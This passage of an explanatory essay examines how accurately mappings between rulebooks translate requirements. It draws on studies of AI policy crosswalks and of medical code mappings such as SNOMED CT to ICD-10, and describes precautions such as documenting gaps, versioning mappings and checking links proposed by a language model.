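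Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, studied crosswalks between AI policy documents. Three AI safety researchers compared the research agenda of the UK's AI safety institute with each of two White House documents on 15 topics, and scored the similarity from 0 to 5. The paper describes their agreement as high. In the published scores, two researchers differed by 0.8 points on average, and all three gave the same score in 8 of the 30 comparisons. One of the comparisons on security got scores of 0 ("almost different content"), 2 and 3 ("partially consistent").

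Five open-weight language models scored the same comparisons, and each model's scores differed from the experts' by an average of between 1 and 2 points. The models were not the strongest of 2026, and their prompts had no worked examples. But another model had already extracted the relevant passages and sorted them by topic, so neither the experts nor the five models had to do the whole task. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using such a system to draft crosswalks for people to review.

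Experts disagree even when they apply a single rulebook. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each technical document in a set complied with an article of the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They gave one document about a credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Some of the disagreement between mappers may therefore come from the rules themselves, as it did between formalisations of the same law.

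### Codes for diseases

Hospitals and researchers have mapped medical codes for decades, and they have measured the losses in more detail. Doctors record conditions in detailed vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, while health authorities compile statistics with the coarser International Classification of Diseases (ICD). These codes describe patients and do not prescribe anything, but norms refer to them, including duties to report certain infections and rules about what an insurer pays.

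*Evaluating MedDRA-to-ICD terminology mappings* examined links between ICD and MedDRA, a vocabulary for reporting the side effects of medicines. Two reviewers checked all 1,804 pairs that an existing database had matched:

| Relation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| exact match | 51.4% |
| MedDRA term broader | 42.1% |
| MedDRA term narrower | 3.8% |
| partial overlap | 2.7% |

The reviewers' kappa was 0.80 before they discussed their differences. The share of exact matches is far higher than in the AI mapping, as expected, since someone had already matched these pairs. Still, nearly half of the pairs would change the scope of a rule and cause problems when it is translated back. When the MedDRA term is broader, someone who has only that term can't tell which narrower condition the patient had, just as nobody could recover "gift" or "loan" from "benefit".

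Losses grow when a translation passes through a third vocabulary. *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* compared ways of converting Read codes, which British family doctors used, into ICD-10, the tenth revision of ICD:

| Route from Read codes to ICD-10 | Imprecise, wrong or missing codes |
|---|---|
| direct, by hand | 31% |
| through SNOMED CT, with the first step checked by hand | 48.2% |
| through SNOMED CT, fully automatic | 65.9% |

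The automatic route left 43.4% of the terms without an ICD-10 code. An organisation saves work by mapping all its rulebooks to one hub, but this may make translation between any two of them less accurate.

Context can sometimes supply the missing detail. ICD-10 has separate codes for male and female infertility, so a doctor's note of "infertility" has no single counterpart. The official map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10 handles such cases with rules that choose a code based on the patient's sex, age or other conditions. These rules work only if the record contains that information.

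The choice of code can affect payments and statistics. Suppose an insurer pays more for diabetes with kidney complications than for diabetes without them, and a mapping replaces the code for the first with the code for the second. The hospital is then underpaid, although the payment rule hasn't changed. National statistics also show a fall in kidney complications that never happened.

Mappers agree more about clinical terms than about policy documents, but they still differ on some. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, two people mapped 827 terms for side effects of medicines to SNOMED CT. An automatic search found equivalents for 63.1%, and both mappers accepted all of these. After searching by hand, one mapper had equivalents for 91.1% of the terms and the other for 85.0%. They differed on 139 terms, or 17%, and settled all of them by discussion.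 The reported kappa of 0.87 must leave out or discount some of these differences, because ordinary kappa can't be higher than the raw rate of agreement, which was 83%.

### How practitioners limit the losses

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers first write down who will use the mapping and for what. A mapping that helps engineers find further reading can include loose connections that would mislead an auditor. They also recommend that mappers have other experts review a sample before doing the rest, and record a reason for every relation. The mapping from NIST's AI framework to the catalogue of controls has typed relations, but the only reason recorded for any entry is the word "functional". The entry that equates workforce diversity with protection against biased systems would have been easier to challenge if it had included a sentence explaining why the two are equal.

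Written rules can make mappers more consistent. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007), two coders developed such rules while matching 972 codes to SNOMED CT.

A good mapping also records what it leaves out. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) sorts the contents of many software security standards under 75 objectives, such as keeping an inventory of the packages a program depends on, and records why it leaves out anything that falls outside the model. A revised NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk, marks whether it covers all or only some parts of a clause. It also identifies a clause, on communication and consultation, that has no counterpart in NIST's framework. A reader of an ordinary crosswalk could easily mistake such a gap for an oversight or miss it.

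Rulebooks change, so each mapping needs a version and a date. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* still lists an older crosswalk but marks it as superseded. Farinha never reuses an identifier, so an old reference can't silently change meaning. But several of the standards in that study have had new editions since the mapping, and someone has to check whether the old links are still correct.

Software can enforce some of these precautions. In *AspisAI* (2026), a language model proposes links between requirements, and a fixed program accepts a link only if both requirements exist, the relation is a permitted type, and the link is consistent with the links NIST publishes between documents. The program catches requirements that the model invented. But it also rejects correct links that NIST has not published, and it would accept a wrong link that agreed with a mistake in NIST's published links.

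Practitioners seldom publish the errors they find in their mappings, so it is hard to tell how well these precautions work. The published mappings are also a favourable sample, because people create and maintain a mapping when two rulebooks are similar enough to make it useful, and may abandon one that causes too much trouble. The figures above could therefore make translation look easier than it would be between two rulebooks chosen at random. They also measure how well items match, and none of the studies checked whether mapping a duty changed anyone's decisions.

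The most important precaution is that a mapping usually doesn't replace the rulebooks. An auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 checks the clauses of that standard, even if a crosswalk differs, and can ask the company about an unclear case. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* similarly keeps all three risk ratings when the three frameworks classify a system differently, instead of merging them. The hospital in the earlier example had neither protection because its deletion program used only the translated rule.
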